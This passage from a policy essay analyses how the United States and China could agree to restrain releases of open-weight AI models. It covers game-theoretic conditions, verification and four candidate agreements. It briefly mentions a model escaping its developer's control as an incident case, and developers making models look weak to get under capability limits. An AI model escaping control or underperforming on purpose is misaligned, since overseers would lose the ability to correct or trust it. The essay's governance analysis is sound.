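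The threat is also harsh, since a single misunderstanding would end the deal forever. Under a more forgiving version, countries would return to restraint after a few rounds of retaliation. A country that breaks the deal gains 1 now and loses 1 in each of those rounds. With two rounds of retaliation, restraint holds if w + w² ≥ 1, which requires a w of at least about 0.62. With one round, it holds only if the government values the future as much as the present.

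Restraint is possible if governments are patient enough, but it isn't certain, because permitting releases in every round is also stable. Governments that put safety first, by contrast, aren't tempted to break a deal that the other side is keeping, but they need to trust that the other side will keep it. A few rounds of kept promises could build that trust.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, every round starts afresh, but a published model stays public. If China published a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, the United States would gain nothing by publishing another one in reply. The threat to publish in return, which sustains the deal, is therefore least believable for the most dangerous models. The United States would more plausibly retaliate with chip controls or tariffs, and China with limits on mineral exports. Both already use these tools in other disputes, so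 they have less left to threaten, although either could offer to relax a control as a reward.

A third country can also break the arrangement. Suppose that in each round there is a probability t that someone else publishes an equivalent model and the deal collapses. Restraint then requires

w × (1 − t) ≥ 1/2

With w at 0.6, the deal survives a 10% risk per round (0.54) but not a 20% risk (0.48). In the second case, the deal fails even though neither country has cheated, because each expects it to end soon and would rather publish first. A change of government in Washington or Beijing could have the same effect as a third country's release.

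### What each side could check

Limits on publishing model weights are unusually easy to monitor in one respect. A country can hide a missile and still use it, but an open model gains users only if developers can find it, and a rival's intelligence service can then find it too and download the weights the same day.

In the repeated game, cooperation is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If a country could break the deal for two rounds before the other noticed, it would receive the payoff of 4 twice, and the condition would become w² ≥ 1/2, or a w of at least 0.71. Secret training is much harder to detect quickly than open publication. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that newer ways of training across many sites make limits on training easier to evade, and recommends countermeasures such as whistleblowing, chip tracking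 and forensic accounting.

Noticing that a model has been published is easier than checking whether it complies with a limit. Anyone can count the model's parameters, but the weights don't record how many tokens the developer used, so an outsider has to estimate the training compute or rely on the developer's figure. Both countries can run the same tests of dangerous abilities on the same file, which they can't do with closed models. They may still disagree about the results, as CAISI and DeepSeek did when DeepSeek rated its V4 Pro much closer to the frontier than CAISI had. A capability limit would also give developers a reason to make their models look weak instead of strong.

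Countries could also disagree about later training. GLM-5.2 could have met a limit on hacking ability that GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, exceeded two months later. The agreement would have to specify in advance whether China would be in breach if someone retrained the published weights past the limit.

All these checks come after release. Checking earlier would mean letting the rival's testers use an unpublished model. They could send it questions through an API without having the weights, but American companies already accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, which means training other models on their answers. So a testing arrangement would need strict limits on the number and kind of questions.

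Private transfers are even harder to detect. Kimi K3 fits on a single hard drive, and a government could pass a model like it to an ally without any public trace. It could also publish a model anonymously and claim it was stolen. An agreement could hold each country responsible for any leak from its territory, whatever the cause. That would encourage governments to guard weights better, but it would work only if countries used the forgiving kind of retaliation, because otherwise a single theft could end the agreement.

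### Four possible agreements

The main proposals differ in how much each government gives up and in what they can do about models that are already public.

| Agreement | What governments promise | How the other side checks | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared publishing threshold | To block releases above an agreed level | Downloads and measures new models | Remain available, so a useful threshold must lie above them |
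| Mutual notice | To warn each other before a major release | Compares the warnings with what appears | Unaffected, unless the duty covers newly found dangers |
| Shared testing | To use common tests and exchange results | Repeats the tests | Both sides can test them now |
| Training treaty | To cap the compute used in training | Monitors chips and data centres | Remain available, but large-scale retraining is banned |

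A shared compute threshold for publishing models most closely resembles the game. The obvious starting point is 10^26 FLOP, which both Washington and Beijing have used in their own rules or proposals. Chinese models were well below it in October, so the threshold would block very little at first. This makes it easier to accept, but it would miss today's models if someone found a cheap way to make them dangerous.

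The same limit on publishing weights would also burden China more, because Chinese companies compete largely by publishing weights, while the leading American ones sell access to closed models. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as chips. In November, the United States removed its export control on model weights, which had exempted open models anyway, so an American president might need new legal powers to keep a promise to block releases. China's draft licensing system would give Beijing such powers.

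Mutual notice would require much less of each country. Companies in China already have to register with the government before exporting listed technology, so Beijing could pass some of that information on. A formal notice would have to come well before the developer's public announcement to be of much use. It wouldn't stop a release, but the other government could warn its hospitals and power companies, or object before the model is out. The duty to notify could also cover models already published. If American researchers found a way to turn a published Chinese model into a capable biological assistant, both countries would benefit from knowing.

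Shared testing could begin with models whose weights are already public, so neither country would have to reveal a secret model. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they are allies and already trust each other. The most sensitive tests would be hard to share, because anyone who read a good test of help with biological weapons could learn which kinds of help matter. The two countries could start with tests on harmless substitute topics, as researchers did when they used medicine to study data filtering.

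The broadest proposal comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of dangerously powerful AI. According to a summary by Rahman, who works there, the proposed treaty would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23. Governments would monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24, and owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, 16 chips would need about seven years to reach the pretraining limit.

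Such a treaty would stop developers from training dangerous models instead of restricting who may download them. It would treat open and closed developers alike and avoid the imbalance between Chinese and American business models. But it would require far more from both countries. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each took more than four times the pretraining compute the treaty would permit. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2 was more than a hundred times the fine-tuning limit.

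Those caps would still leave a gap for weights that are already public. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 1,000 reasoning examples would take about one-eightieth of the compute at which monitoring begins. Registration could also affect people who only run models. Kimi K3 may need more than 16 chips, so a hospital group running it on its own machines might have to register them.

The most realistic first steps are for countries to notify each other of releases and jointly test public models, since neither requires a government to forgo a release. For the same reason, these steps alone wouldn't lead other countries to match one country's restraint.

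### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi took a step in this direction in Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), says Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

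The announcement didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. A model escaping its developer's control seems an obvious case, but it's unclear whether publishing a dangerous model would count. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). He also named distillation as an issue blocking cooperation.

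On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda, in which he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the shared-testing design, but exchanging methods is a smaller step than agreeing on common tests, and a much smaller one than agreeing to act on the results.

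Accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't defined them. The full Chinese readout, in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor a session of the AI dialogue. In it, Xi calls on both countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides promised an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than one for AI.

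Bessent gave the most specific account of any agreement on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously. This might reduce the risk of accidental war, but it doesn't affect what companies publish.

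Trump's other statements make a binding limit on releases look unlikely. On the day of the September talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). In Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that shortly before that trip, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

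These positions are more compatible than they sound. A president who accepts guardrails only if the United States can keep its lead under them is putting leadership first, but in the repeated game such a government can still keep a deal if it expects China to keep it too. However, Trump also said that China has no guardrails, which suggests that he expects little restraint from Beijing. He overlooked at least one guardrail, China's export registration duty, which has been in force since October.

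China's position is easier to agree with because it is vaguer. Xi speaks of human control and common governance without proposing a limit on what Chinese companies may publish. The chip rule that Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting did not help the chances of agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, who told Bloomberg that summits were unlikely to bring "any substantive change".

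The leaders have another chance at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian news report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). The agenda includes new technologies, but also "eliminating burdensome regulations", as Trump put it when he announced the venue (TRT World, *Trump announces Miami will host 2026 G20 summit*, 2025). The G20's foreign ministers ended their October meeting without a joint statement (The Rio Times, *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the presence of countries at war with each other, so the failure is weak evidence about AI, but it does make a deal on open models seem more likely to come from the two presidents than from the whole group.

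### Countries without frontier laboratories

A deal between the American and Chinese presidents would affect many countries that had no part in it. Two rich democracies have built on Chinese open models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten AI 3.0, which received government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, is based on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Alibaba's Qwen. If the US and China stopped the release of stronger open models, Japan and Singapore could keep the ones they had, but they would have to build on those as they aged, train their own or pay for access to closed models.

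Countries other than the United States and China might reasonably object that an agreement to limit publishing weights favors those two. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn a similar complaint for decades, because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the others give them up. But that treaty offers the others help with civil nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. A limit on publishing weights would let American and Chinese companies keep using and selling their best models, and could offer other countries nothing in return.

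These countries also have something to gain from restraint. The ARTEX attacks crossed many borders, and an epidemic would spread to countries that had never published a model. A government that can't win the race has little lead to lose and is just as exposed to misuse, so it may be more willing than the US government to put safety first. It may object more to having no say in the limits than to the limits themselves.

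Mistral's interests could lead France to support or undermine a limit agreed by the United States and China. If the threshold lay well above Mistral's models, the company could keep publishing while its larger Chinese competitors withheld theirs, and it might win some of their users. If Mistral later reached the threshold, it would face a limit that France had not helped to set. The French government could enforce the limit anyway, or let Mistral release the kind of models that the United States and China were withholding. If Mistral had enough computing power, letting it do so would raise t, the risk that a third country breaks the deal. Negotiators would therefore need to include any country that could soon train a model above the threshold, even if only one company there could do it.

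China has already built a forum for a wider group. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with the UN secretary-general present. One commentator in Homeland Security Newswire sees it as a way to carry Chinese models abroad and warns that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it. The organisation is too new to show how it will use its influence. It could collect release notices or publish test results for countries that can't afford their own institute. But the US government is unlikely to accept limits written by a body based in Shanghai, and Trump's objection to global rules would also apply to one based in Geneva.

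Such countries would find it easier to accept a delay on releases than a ban. If open models now trail closed ones by 4 to 8 months, a six-month delay would put their users 10 to 14 months behind, which is a real disadvantage but not permanent exclusion. Access to closed models in the meantime would reduce that disadvantage, but after the suspension of Fable 5 in June, these countries might not trust Washington to maintain that access.
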